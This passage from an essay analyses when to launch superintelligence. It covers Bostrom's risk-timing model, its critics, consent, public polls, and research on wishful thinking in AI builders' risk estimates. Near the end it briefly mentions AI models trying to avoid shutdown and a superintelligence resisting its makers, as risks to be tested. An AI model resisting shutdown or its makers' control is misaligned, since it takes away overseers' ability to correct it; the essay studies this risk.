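Without time preference, the selfish man of 40 is more cautious than someone who cares equally about everyone alive, because many living people are old or ill and may not survive a delay. Counting future generations lowers the limit on acceptable risk further, though not to zero. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* calls it surprising how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole.

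A time preference of 3% removes most of the difference between counting only the living and counting everybody. Someone with this preference would accept a 12% risk even if they gave future people the same standing as present ones, because nearly all future people live too far in the future to count for much. The higher limits in that column depend on life getting better after success. If life stayed as good as it is now, the same time preference would slightly lower every limit in the table.

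### "Astronomical Waste"

The best-known argument for putting safety far ahead of speed also comes from Bostrom. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with a calculation that seems to favor speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster could support 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time, so each second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

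He then argues that a utilitarian should draw the opposite conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could cause would last for years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, the same expected loss as a 1% risk of never having that future. Since galaxies last longer than a billion years, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

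The delay worth accepting to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point depends heavily on one's values. If we count only deaths among people now alive, it is about 16 months. For a selfish man of 40 it is about three years, and for a selfish man of 75 about three months. Pure time preference changes the utilitarian's answer even more. At 3% a year, the answer falls to about four months if life after success would be enormously better than life now. The argument for extreme patience therefore depends on a time preference very close to zero, as well as concern for people who might never exist.

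The 2003 paper also contains an early version of Bostrom's 2026 argument. On a person-affecting view, extinction would deprive each living person of about 40 years of life, which he considered a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease. Future people hardly count on this view, because almost anything that affects the distant future also changes who is conceived, so the existence of nearly every future person depends on what we do.

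However, some people now alive might survive to enjoy the benefits of advanced technology. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%, and the benefits could include billions of years of life. Someone with a person-affecting view should therefore care about speed as well as safety, and weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people die of old age before the technology arrives.

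Häggström calls the 2026 paper's focus on living people very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. It does differ from what Bostrom had emphasised before, but he had drawn much the same conclusion from the same premise in 2003. He has not yet followed the new paper with a similar analysis that counts future generations. He said he had planned one but left it for future work "which might never get done".

### The case for counting only people alive today

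Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI, has defended faster AI development for the sake of people now alive. He objects that counting potential people reduces them to a rounding error. Eight billion people are less than a ten-trillionth of 10<sup>23</sup>. On the figures in "Astronomical Waste", a year's delay would be justified if it lowered the risk of extinction by one in a billion, even though 62 million people would die during that year. Barnett calls this way of thinking "ghastly", and says he would reject it even if he thought AI was more dangerous than he does.

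He also argues that delay would do grave harm to billions of people. He says that if someone stops a cure from appearing before his cancer kills him, that person has harmed him, even if they call his death a forgone benefit. He compares a government that forces AI companies to pause to someone who prevents an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head.

Barnett's other main argument is that human values will probably not last. Values have changed in every generation, and he sees no reason for this to stop once people have aligned the first superhuman AI systems. Unless something fixes values permanently, the beings who settle the galaxies may share none of ours. Aligning AI would then only delay the loss of the future we want. On this view, the benefit of alignment is no longer astronomical, and curing ageing for people now alive becomes a serious competing priority.

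People's behaviour also gives the living-only view some support. Birth rates are falling around the world, and governments spend far more on current services than on protecting people centuries from now. Bostrom answered one critic by pointing out that governments give little attention even to living people in other countries. This doesn't show that future people should count for nothing, but it makes it harder to dismiss a builder as a monster for giving them little weight.

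### Why concern for the living need not favour speed

Barnett admits that his case for moving faster depends largely on the risk being low. The risk matters even if only people now alive count, because extinction would kill all of them. One critic who thought the risk was high said that counting only the living would still justify waiting around ten years to build AI far beyond human ability.

Häggström makes little use of future generations in his case for caution. He thinks there is a lot to be said for longtermism, the view that our effects on the distant future matter enormously, but he has come to see it as an impractical detour. If AI may kill us and our families by 2030, he sees little reason to argue about people who would live a million years from now. He puts the present risk well into double-digit percentages, while Barnett thinks it is low, so much of their disagreement would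 remain even if they agreed on whose lives count.

The surgeon comparison helps Barnett less than it seems to, because a surgeon normally endangers one patient, who has agreed to the operation. If the operation had a 10% chance of killing everyone in the city, the police would have a good reason to stop it, even though the patient might die without it. Another participant in the debate objected that slowing research is more like retiring a year before discovering a cure than like poisoning someone. Barnett can fairly reply that a government that bans research does more than decline to help, but whether the ban is justified still depends on the size of the risk to everyone else.

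The argument from changing values is also weaker than it looks. One reply was that a ten-year-old should avoid being hit by a car even though she will have different values at thirty. Barnett answered that the right comparison is a 90-year-old woman, who will die soon anyway. But slow change among people who talk to and learn from each other seems much less bad than a sudden takeover by machines with alien goals. Values might also change less if people gained more control over their future.

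On Bostrom's reasoning, a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk is worth a delay of 10,000 years even if a good future has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting. To bring the delay down to 16 months, Barnett would have to put that chance at about one in eight million. Such tiny probabilities are hard to take seriously, which is a difficulty for both sides. Häggström himself hesitates to rely on calculations that multiply a very small probability by a very large number of lives.

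Living people's own wishes create another problem for the narrow view. Häggström complains that Bostrom's analysis considers almost only how long and how pleasantly people live. Häggström is alive today and cares about future generations, but the calculation leaves out this preference. A person-affecting view could give weight to his preference without giving any to the unborn. How much this would lower the acceptable risk depends on how strongly people want humanity to survive after they die.

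### Repeating the gamble

A rule that seems sensible for one year can be disastrous if applied year after year. Suppose a government slows AI only when another year's delay would lower the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point, which is slightly more than the share of people who die each year. Critics of the living-only view point out that this government would accept a risk of up to 1% to avoid each year of delay. At 1% a year, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 69 years, and the chance of extinction within a century would be 63%.

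Someone who wants the living to have very long lives can reply that this goal would not require repeated gambles. If superintelligence ended death from ageing, far fewer people would die during a year's delay to any later technology. At the 0.07% yearly death rate that Bostrom assumes after success, the same reasoning would justify a risk of only about 0.07% for each year of delay avoided. So the objection does not refute the case for a single gamble with a good chance of ending most deaths.

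It is much stronger against a company that releases a series of risky models, none of which cures ageing, because the risks add up.

The same reasoning would have appealed to earlier generations, who also faced death. If ten generations had each accepted a 20% risk of extinction for a remedy that failed, humanity would have had only an 11% chance of surviving all ten. People in the past could have rejected the gamble because they had no realistic prospect of curing ageing. A builder today therefore needs good evidence that AI can deliver a cure, since wanting one doesn't make it likely.

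One danger of delay is that each new group of leaders may choose to prolong it. Bostrom imagines that the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, so they prefer to wait a few decades, and by then their equally young and healthy successors also prefer to wait. He thinks competition would probably stop this from going on forever, but it could happen if a single powerful actor or an international body controlled the launch date.

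### An open case for personal survival

In November 2023 an anonymous contributor to LessWrong, an online forum with many members who worry about AI, stated a selfish version of the argument. The contributor wanted to balance caution and recklessness so that AGI arrives at the last possible moment, "so that I and my close ones do not die". They said they had never met anyone else who expressed this view, and that people reacted with suspicion or hostility when they mentioned it in person, though they might have misread the reactions.

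The author acknowledged that the proposal gambles the whole future of civilisation on the survival of a few people. But they argued that it was consistent and fitted how most people behave, since people care much more about themselves and their families than about distant generations. The author wondered whether many others secretly agreed, and whether this could explain some of the disagreement over pausing AI.

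The proposal calls for waiting until the last possible moment, rather than for maximum speed, to leave as much time as possible for safety research. For a healthy person of 40 with no older relatives to consider, that might be a decade or more. Adding a parent of 75 could bring the date forward a long way. The author also worried about waiting too long, because a political movement to pause AI might become too strong to reverse.

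Several readers disagreed. One thought the author would gain more by making AI safer than by making it arrive sooner, since it was coming quickly anyway. Another said that most decent people would give up their lives to stop their civilisation going extinct. The post is good evidence that at least one person knowingly holds a preference like the invented builder B's. It is very weak evidence of how common the preference is, and the author gave no sign of leading an AI company.

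### Old and young, sick and healthy

The same post notes that choosing a date for AGI also means choosing who will die before it arrives. Nobody could compensate those people afterwards. The author suspected that people who were about to miss the date might try to build AGI on their own, although few would have the resources.

In the earlier example of American men, waiting 12 years for the risk to fall from 20% would raise a 40-year-old's chance of reaching a very long life by about nine percentage points, but more than half of today's 75-year-olds would die during the wait. An immediate launch would give them the same 80% chance as everyone else, so each of them would lose far more from the delay than a 40-year-old would gain. But only about one person in ten worldwide is over 65, so the smaller gains of younger people could add up to more.

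Bostrom thinks fairness strengthens the case for an earlier date. On a prioritarian view, a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. The old and sick have less time left, and people who are poor or miserable have less to lose if AI kills everyone and more to gain if it goes well. Bostrom adds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, because their lower life expectancy outweighs the fact that they are younger.

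The argument depends on what makes someone worse off. An old person has fewer years left, but has already had more years than a child who might die in an AI catastrophe. Bostrom gives the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic disease, who will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50. Only one dose is available, and he finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it simply for having lived less so far. He suggests comparing total lifespans instead, which would give the two an equal claim.

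This is a reasonable answer for that case, because both patients would otherwise die at the same age. But an early launch of superintelligence could kill a child of 10 to save a man of 75, who has already lived much longer than the child would have. Comparing total lifespans gives a strong reason to protect the child, though it also favours a young person with a fatal disease who cannot wait for a later launch.

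Bostrom's argument that a fast launch helps the worst-off also assumes that poor people would receive the new medicine. It would largely fail if rich countries or AI companies kept the treatments for themselves.

### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

A footnote in Bostrom's paper allows p(doom) to mean the expected share of the population that dies when superintelligence is launched, instead of the chance that everybody dies. A reader noticed the troubling implication that the simplest model, which compares launching now with never launching, would favour killing 97% of people for certain if the other 3% could then live for another 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years per person, slightly more than the 40 they would have had otherwise.

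Most people would find this deal horrifying. The reader argued that Bostrom's original gamble is even worse for anyone who cares at all about the future, because a 97% chance of extinction would probably leave nobody alive, while the deal would leave about 240 million survivors who could rebuild. The more cautious models have the same problem. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the basic timing model is when the risk is still about 32%.

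Bostrom denied that he had called a 97% risk acceptable. He also gave two reasons why the deal might be worse than the gamble. First, killing people may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the expected results are the same. Second, a lottery that kills some people while others live for centuries produces a very unequal outcome, which some people consider bad in itself.

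His distinction between killing and allowing is a good defence for an onlooker who decides not to interfere, but a poor one for a builder, because someone who launches a system they believe has a 32% chance of killing everyone does much more than allow progress to continue. The point about equality doesn't help much either, since everyone dying together is perfectly equal but still worse than some people surviving.

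### What consent would require

Unlike a surgical patient, most of the people an AI builder endangers have not agreed to the risk. The builder's honest preference can explain why they want to go ahead, but it doesn't give them the right to risk other people's lives.

The first nuclear test, in July 1945, is a partial precedent. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, but they concluded that this was very unlikely and went ahead. Häggström points out that the written report, dated 1946, still described further work on the question as highly desirable. The public had no say because the project was secret. The scientists turned out to be right about the physics, but that does not show that they were entitled to decide for everyone.

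Häggström accepts that requiring everyone to agree would be unworkable. One refusal could stop any project that affected the whole world, including many that have made people richer and healthier. But if a project can go ahead despite some refusals, the people who refused have not given informed consent in the medical sense. He therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand the subject. In his later criticism of Bostrom, he proposes the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum.

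A majority vote would be much better than a decision by a few executives, but if 60% of people voted to accept a 20% risk, they would still impose it on the other 3.2 billion. Some of those people might not want a longer life, or might have no hope of getting the treatment. Children and people not yet born would have no vote.

Häggström calls it "shockingly elitist" that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. Bostrom told another critic that one can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who ought to make it. A patient normally has the final say about an operation, but still benefits from a careful analysis of the risks. He added that the real decision about AI will probably come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so people may reasonably want to know which decision to push for.

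This is a good reason to do the analysis, but it would not justify acting on the analysis alone. A doctor who calculated that an operation would lengthen a patient's life would still need the patient's consent. Häggström also considers the reply that people would want the gamble if they understood their own interests. He calls this a form of paternalism, and says he doesn't oppose every form, but does oppose one that offers people longer lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

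A ban on AGI would also be imposed on people who have not agreed to it, including people dying of cancer who cannot get back the time lost waiting for safer AI. No policy will have everyone's agreement, so consent can't be the only test. However, governments that delay AGI can change course if they learn that they were too cautious, and many of the people affected would still be alive to benefit, whereas nobody could correct a mistake that caused extinction.

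### What the public says it wants

Polls suggest that most Americans want more caution about AI. In July 2023, a YouGov poll of about 1,000 voters for the AI Policy Institute found that 72% preferred slowing down AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up. The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults in 2025. About 64% said nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever build it, while 5% supported fast development with little regulation.

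Both organisations campaign for stricter controls on AI, so their framing of the questions warrants some caution. Neither poll asked people for the highest extinction risk they would accept, so we can't compare the answers directly with Bostrom's limits. "Proven safe" suggests a low limit, but respondents may not have considered what they would give up by waiting. Häggström expects that the average person would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, though this is his impression rather than a survey result.

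People are also less eager for a much longer life than some AI enthusiasts assume. In *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013), the Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults whether they would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120. Fifty-six percent said no and 38% said yes, although 68% thought most other people would want the treatments.

People answer differently when they are asked to assume good health. *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (Donner, Fortney and colleagues, 2016) found that about 80% of 1,000 people surveyed would want to live to 120 or longer if they were sure to stay mentally and physically young. Joe Betts-LaCroix, who co-wrote the paper, later co-founded Retro Biosciences, the longevity company that Altman funded. The difference from Pew's result suggests that many people who reject a longer life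 are afraid of a longer old age, as Bostrom argues, though the two surveys used different samples and questions.

Older people do not seem to want life extension more than younger people do. In *Who wants to live forever?* (2021), Michael Barnett and Jessica Helphrey asked 911 American adults about a hypothetical treatment that would stop ageing. Willingness to take it did not differ between age groups, and in each group more people said no than yes. Only 46 people were in the oldest group, so the result for them is uncertain. The conflict between generations may still be smaller than Bostrom's model implies, because many old people would not want the life extension that is supposed to make them hurry.

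None of these surveys asked whether people would accept a risk of extinction in return for a longer life. Someone who would take a safe life-extending treatment might still refuse to risk everyone's life to get it.

Research on attitudes to extinction partly supports both sides of the argument about future generations. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States, asking them to compare a world with no catastrophe, one where a catastrophe kills 80% of people, and one where it kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter of those asked in the plainest terms thought that going from 80% to 100% was worse than going from no catastrophe to 80%. Most people were apparently thinking about the immediate deaths, much as Barnett recommends.

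But when the researchers described a catastrophe that sterilised people instead of killing them, nearly half of participants thought the final step to extinction was the worse one. When told that humanity would otherwise have a very long and extremely good future, about three-quarters thought so. AI leaders often promise such a future, so people who believe the promise may also find extinction hardest to accept.

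## How a hoped-for benefit can distort a risk estimate

People who want a very good future from AI may also come to believe that such a future is more likely than the evidence suggests. The invented builder C makes this kind of error about the odds, putting the risk at 2% when the evidence supports 25%. Psychologists and economists have studied such errors for decades, mostly with card games, health scares and sport. Their experiments, whose participants were not building AI, show that wishes can change beliefs, though less reliably than one might expect.

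### How people reach the conclusion they want

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), an influential psychology paper, argues that people who want to believe something try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and believe it only if they succeed. But their wishes affect which facts and rules they use to build the case. Because they don't notice this, they keep an "illusion of objectivity".

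Hoping for a benefit can lead people to search their memory selectively. In experiments that Kunda describes, researchers led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was. The first group recalled more occasions when they had behaved like introverts, and recalled them faster. Similarly, someone hoping that AGI will be safe might recall the many days when AI models did no harm more easily than the attack on Hugging Face.

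People also examine unwelcome evidence more critically. Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of it found the article less convincing than women who drank little, but only when the article described the danger as serious. Men showed no such difference. Men and women had probably started with similar beliefs about caffeine, so the women who drank a lot were most likely less convinced because the article threatened them personally.

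An experiment on capital punishment is harder to interpret. Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents two studies, one finding that executions deter crime and the other that they do not. People were more critical of the methods in the study they disagreed with. But they might have done this even without preferring either answer, because it is reasonable to look harder at a surprising result. Participants on both sides had moved towards the conclusion of whichever study they read first, before the researchers gave them a list of possible criticisms. People seem to accept unwelcome evidence when they can't find anything wrong with it. Most evidence about future AI has real weaknesses, so a builder who wants to reject it can usually find a respectable reason.

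Stopping an analysis early can bias the result even if every step is competent. Kunda reports Arie Kruglanski's theory that people with different wishes reason in much the same way but stop at different points. Suppose a careful analysis of AI risk is equally likely to give 10% or 40%, for an average of 25%. A builder who hopes for a low estimate accepts 10% immediately, but after getting 40% repeats the analysis once and accepts the second answer. The builder's final estimate will average 17.5%.

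Expertise does not fully protect against this distortion. The legal scholar Dan Kahan says in *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether it supports the exciting conclusion they want. Knowledge may even help someone construct a justification. Kunda discusses a study in which men who knew only trivial things about a woman, such as her preferred foods and colours, did not rate her as more likeable when they expected to date her. In earlier studies, where people had richer information, they did prefer those they expected to date. An AI researcher has enough information to build a case for either optimism or pessimism.

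### Four estimates that hope could bend

In Bostrom's timing model, the best launch date depends on the chance of catastrophe, how fast waiting makes superintelligence safer, and how long a person would live without AGI. A fuller calculation would also include how soon after a launch new medicine would arrive. A personal stake could bias any of these four estimates, but a comforting error would not always lead someone to favor an earlier launch.

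In the earlier example, a 40-year-old American man faces a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year. He does best by waiting about 12 years.

| Estimate | Comforting belief | Effect on his best wait | Belief that would support a much earlier launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | It is low | Shorter | It is low |
| How fast waiting improves safety | Very fast | Shorter | Very slow or very fast |
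| How soon success would extend life | Soon after launch | Longer | Many years after launch |
| How long he would live without AGI | A long time | Longer | A short time |

If he believes the medicine will arrive 20 years after the launch, he has to survive until then to benefit. He is then like a 60-year-old who expects the medicine immediately, so his best wait falls from 12 years to about four. Believing he has the health of a 60-year-old would have the same effect. Optimism about either medicine or his own health would make him more patient.

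The answer changes if the builder can only launch now or never. In that case, expecting AGI to bring medical advances soon raises the risk he will accept, because success is worth more to him. Expecting to live a long time without AGI lowers it, because he has more to lose.

The wish to feel better and the wish to justify a plan can lead to different beliefs. A frightened man might persuade himself that he is healthy and has time to wait, while a man who has already decided to move fast might dwell on his poor health, or on how little safety researchers can learn before they have a finished system. Kunda's account covers both motives, but the economic model and most of the experiments below concern beliefs that make people feel better.

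### The pleasure of expecting a good future

Economists have a formal explanation of why comforting beliefs might persist. People enjoy looking forward to good things, so optimism makes them happier today, but it also leads them to make worse decisions. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, define the best beliefs for a person as those that maximise

*W* = E[(1/*T*) Σ Ê(*U* | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>)],

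where the sum runs over the *T* periods of the person's life. *U* is how well their life goes as a whole, and *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is what has happened up to period *t*. Ê is the average the person expects, given their own beliefs, while E is the average under the true probabilities. The person acts on their own beliefs, so optimism raises what they hope for but can lower what they get.

With only two periods, one before the outcome is known and one after, this becomes

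*W* = ½[Ê(*U*) + E(*U*)].

Half of the person's well-being comes from what they expect, and half from what really happens on average.

In this model, a little optimism usually makes a person better off. Slightly higher hopes are pleasant, and a choice that is slightly worse than the best one does almost no harm. Brunnermeier and Parker describe the gain from optimism as first-order and the loss as second-order. Doubling a belief's distance from the truth roughly doubles the gain and quadruples the loss, at least while the error is small.

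The next table applies this to the 40-year-old man, who is assumed to control the launch date. The true risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. He is right about the yearly fall but may be wrong about the starting risk. *U* is 1 if he reaches the very long life he wants and 0 otherwise. These figures do not come from Brunnermeier and Parker's paper or from Bostrom's.

| Starting risk he believes in | How long he waits | Chance of success he expects | Real chance of success |
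|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 years | 89% | 89% |
| 15% | 10–11 years | 91% | 89% |
| 10% | 8 years | 93% | 89% |
| 5% | 4–5 years | 95% | 86% |
| 2% | None | 98% | 80% |

Lowering his estimate from 20% to 10% raises the chance he expects by more than three percentage points and lowers his real chance by less than one. If he lowers it to 2%, the harm from launching too soon cancels out the pleasure he gets from the extra hope. The average of the last two columns is highest when he believes the risk is about 7%.

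That belief would be much worse for everyone else, because he would launch after about six years instead of 12, when the risk of killing everyone was about 10% instead of 6%. The model counts only his own well-being, so it includes the chance of his own death but not the deaths of the other eight billion people he would put at risk.

Brunnermeier and Parker do not think people consciously choose their beliefs in this way. They suggest that people start out optimistic and think harder when a mistake would do them serious harm, but they admit that this account of the brain is speculative. The model implies that we should expect more optimism where the hoped-for future is very attractive and errors do the believer little harm, but it does not show that AI builders are biased.

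Brunnermeier and Parker summarise a related model of dangerous jobs by George Akerlof and William Dickens. In the model, workers choose an industry knowing that they will later play down its hazards to feel less afraid, and they may then fail to invest in safety equipment. An AI researcher who finds it unbearable to think about extinction every day could come to neglect safety in the same way, even without hoping for a longer life.

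### Do wishes change probabilities?

People often expect what they want. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Herbert Hoover's predicted that their own candidate would win. But expectations can also shape preferences, and the news people follow can shape both. Similarly, AI companies may attract people who already think the risk is low. To show that a wish changes a belief, researchers need to change the wish and hold everything else constant.

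*The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviewed 17 reports of experiments on whether wanting an outcome makes people more likely to expect it. Most of the experiments used games of chance. In a typical design, people knew what proportion of a pack of cards was marked and said whether they expected to draw a marked card. Sometimes they would win something by drawing one, and sometimes they would lose something.

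The first experiment of this kind, by Rose Marks in 1951, found a large effect in children. When only one card in ten was a picture card, almost half of them expected to draw one if it would win them a point, but none did if it would lose them a point. Adults showed a smaller effect in a later version, in which 61% expected a marked card when it would win points and 48% when it would lose them.

| What people judged | Samples | People | Average effect of wanting an outcome |
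|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it would happen, in games of chance | 12 | 841 | Odds of predicting it 2.26 times as high |
| How likely it was, in games of chance | 9 | 286 | 0.01 standard deviations |
| How likely it was, in more realistic contests | 5 | 409 | 0.20 standard deviations |

The effect on yes-or-no predictions was substantial. The odds that people predicted a card were 2.26 times as high when it would win them money as when it would lose them money. If half of people would predict a losing card, about 69% would predict a winning one. But the effect disappeared when researchers asked for a probability or a level of confidence.

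One explanation is that people who know half the cards are marked can answer "50%" when asked for a probability, but they still have to guess when asked whether the next card will be marked. The effect on predictions also tended to be largest when half the cards were marked, so that neither guess was better than the other. *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) reports five more experiments, whose results supported this "biased-guessing" explanation.

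Taken at face value, this suggests that a builder's hopes are more likely to change their yes-or-no prediction about whether we will be all right than their estimate of the risk of catastrophe. But nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe as they can for a card draw, so the experiments on realistic contests are more relevant. An effect of 0.20 standard deviations is small. The average person who wants an outcome gives it a higher probability than do about 58% of people who don't want it.

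The realistic experiments also had conflicting results. In two of them, people assigned to arbitrary teams thought their own team was more likely to win at darts. In a trivia contest that Krizan and Windschitl ran, people were too optimistic about their teammate's chances on easy topics and too pessimistic on hard ones, with no overall bias in the teammate's favour. In another experiment, the chance to win a lottery ticket if the stock market moved a particular way had no detectable effect on people's forecasts.

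Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people restrain their wishful thinking when they expect someone to check their judgement. Estimates of extinction risk are almost impossible to check. Nobody would be left after an extinction to conclude that an estimate of 2% was too low, and survival would not settle whether 2% or 25% was right, because it is likely under either estimate. A forecast that AGI will arrive by a particular year is much easier to check.

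Feedback doesn't always make people less optimistic. Massey (2011) suggested that experience would help people tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones without reducing their optimism. The study followed American football fans through a season, and Bownds (2011) reports that they were as optimistic after four months of results as after four weeks. AI builders have far less feedback to learn from, since no one has built a superintelligence.

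### Fear as a source of wishful thinking

Most earlier laboratory experiments on wishful thinking offered people something good, and their results have been hard to reproduce. One experiment that found wishful thinking failed to replicate in 2022, when a new team found pessimism instead. A 2019 study found wishful thinking in only one of its three tasks. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues describe these results in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024). They suspected that people deceive themselves more readily about things they fear.

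In their first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam watched a striped pattern flash on a screen for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. In some trials a left tilt meant a one-in-three chance of a mild but painful electric shock within the next eight seconds, and in others a right tilt did. People's answers didn't affect the shock, and they could win money for being correct, so the best policy was to report what they saw.

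People correctly identified the safe pattern 72.3% of the time and the dangerous one 68.6%. Their stated confidence showed a similar bias, so the effect was not confined to guesses. Three online experiments then replaced the shocks with monetary losses.

| Task | Threat | People | Drop in accuracy for threatening patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tilted pattern | Shock | 60 | 4.1 points |
| One tilted pattern | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | 221 | 16.5 points |
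| Eight patterns in a row | Loss of £1 | 426 | 4.3 points |
| Whether more dots were red or blue | Loss of £1 | 407 | 8.5 points |

Across all four experiments, average accuracy was 78.1% for safe patterns and 69.8% for threatening ones. Guessing would have been right half the time, so the threat removed almost a third of people's advantage over guessing. Harder patterns produced more wishful thinking. In the shock experiment, it was about two percentage points for easy patterns and eight for the hardest.

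In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, Engelmann and colleagues described the same kind of payment as either a loss or a gain. People showed wishful thinking when it was described as a loss, but were somewhat pessimistic when it was described as a gain. This may explain why earlier experiments that offered prizes had mixed results.

If the same holds for AI, the hope of more money or fame may distort a builder's judgement less than the fear of death does. Someone who dreads dying of old age could become too confident that superintelligence will arrive in time to prevent it. But an AI catastrophe is frightening too, so fear could make people underestimate the risk whether or not they had anything to gain from AGI. A p(doom) that is too low therefore doesn't by itself show that a personal stake caused the error.

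Engelmann and colleagues' findings may not apply to AI builders. Their experiments tested judgements that took seconds and had small consequences, while a builder can think about AI risk for years and discuss it with critics. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious but increased wishful thinking by only about 2.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. People also differed in fairly stable ways, and some showed the opposite bias, so we can infer little about any particular AI leader from the average effect.

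### When benefits make a technology feel safer

Hearing about a technology's benefits may make people think it is safer, even if they have no special stake in it. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson gave people short descriptions of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. People who read that a technology's benefits were high tended to judge its risks to be lower, even though the description made no claim about risks. Information about risks could also change how people judged the benefits.

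In another experiment in the same paper, people judged various technologies and activities under time pressure, which strengthened their tendency to see beneficial things as safe and dangerous things as useless. Finucane and colleagues concluded that people base their judgements of both risk and benefit on an overall feeling about a technology. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendić and colleagues repeated the experiment with descriptions and again found that people's judgements of risk and benefit moved in opposite directions.

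A more beneficial technology isn't necessarily safer. A more capable AI system could cure more diseases and also be harder to control. Someone who judged the system only by their good feeling about it would miss this connection between benefit and risk.

This experiment does not show that participants were protecting a hope of their own. They were forming impressions of familiar technologies from very little information, and some may have reasonably assumed that society would not use something highly dangerous. The result is better evidence of how the public might respond to talk of AI ending disease than of how someone who has studied AI risk for years might respond. It could apply to builders if their warm feelings about curing disease influence their judgment on the separate question of control.

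### Do people expect AGI just in time to save them?

The closest existing test on AI concerns predicted dates. In the early 1990s the computer scientist Pattie Maes noticed that people who predicted that human minds would be uploaded into computers tended to expect it around the time they would turn 70. The writer Kevin Kelly later named this pattern the Maes-Garreau law, after her and the journalist Joel Garreau. The law holds that people expect a life-saving technology to arrive just before they would otherwise die.

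If hope leads people to expect AGI just before their own death, their forecasts should vary with their age. Suppose two people, aged 30 and 60, both expect to live to 80. The younger would put AGI nearly 50 years away and the older nearly 20. If hope had no effect on their forecasts, there would be no reason for their ages to produce this difference.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing to* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the claim on 95 published forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. They compared each predicted date with the forecaster's life expectancy and found no cluster just before the expected deaths. More than a third of the forecasts put AI about 15 to 25 years after they were made. Experts and non-experts made broadly similar forecasts.

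The research group AI Impacts later also concluded that the law probably does not hold for human-level AI. Kurzweil does fit it, though. In 1999, at 51, he predicted human-level AI by 2029, the year he turns 81. A few striking cases like his could have made the pattern look general, and his age may not have influenced his forecast.

The 2012 result is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, but it does not rule out other biases. If most forecasters wanted to see AGI and all brought their dates forward by ten years, comparing their forecasts with their ages would not reveal the bias. The sample was also small and included only people who chose to publish a forecast. They may have favoured dates close enough to be exciting but far enough away that nobody would soon prove them wrong.

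The test has become less useful as forecasts have shortened. Someone who expects AGI within ten years will probably live to see it whether they are 40 or 65, so we can learn little about their motives from their age. Armstrong and Sotala also did not test estimates of catastrophic risk, and a builder could give an unbiased date for AGI while still underestimating the danger.

### Builders would die too

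One objection is that AI builders have a stronger reason to judge the risk correctly than someone whose mistakes would harm only strangers, because a catastrophe would kill the builders too. This has some experimental support. Kunda reviews many studies in which people who cared about being accurate thought more carefully and showed less bias. Brunnermeier and Parker also expect beliefs to be more realistic when errors do more harm. For the man in the table above, who controls the launch date, believing the risk is 2% lowers his real chance of success by nine percentage points.

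Few people have that much control. If the man's decision had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the launch date, the same false belief would lower his chances by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but it would comfort him just as much. An engineer at a large AI company may be in roughly this position. If a thousand engineers each underestimate the risk because doing so is comforting, they may together produce a dangerous system, even though no single engineer's belief matters much.

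A chief executive has more influence, and so a better reason to estimate the risk accurately. However, an executive who thinks that rivals will build AGI anyway may conclude that their own caution would change very little. An executive who believes this has less reason to correct a comforting error about the risk. The belief may also be true, in which case the executive has less control over whether they survive than their position suggests.

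Wanting to be accurate reduces wishful thinking most when effort can improve accuracy. Engelmann and colleagues varied the bonus for correct answers, with the larger bonuses up to 200 times the smaller ones. In the first three experiments, larger bonuses did not measurably reduce wishful thinking, because trying harder did little to help people identify the patterns. In the dot-counting task, people had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots, and larger bonuses reduced wishful thinking among those who put in more effort and became more accurate. Football fans, who could not work out next week's result by trying harder, remained too optimistic even when researchers offered up to $50 for accuracy.

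A company can test whether its current AI model tries to avoid being switched off, and more testing will usually improve the answer. But it cannot yet observe how a superintelligent system would behave after gaining the power to resist its makers. On questions like that, even people who strongly want to be right may still believe the answer they find comforting.

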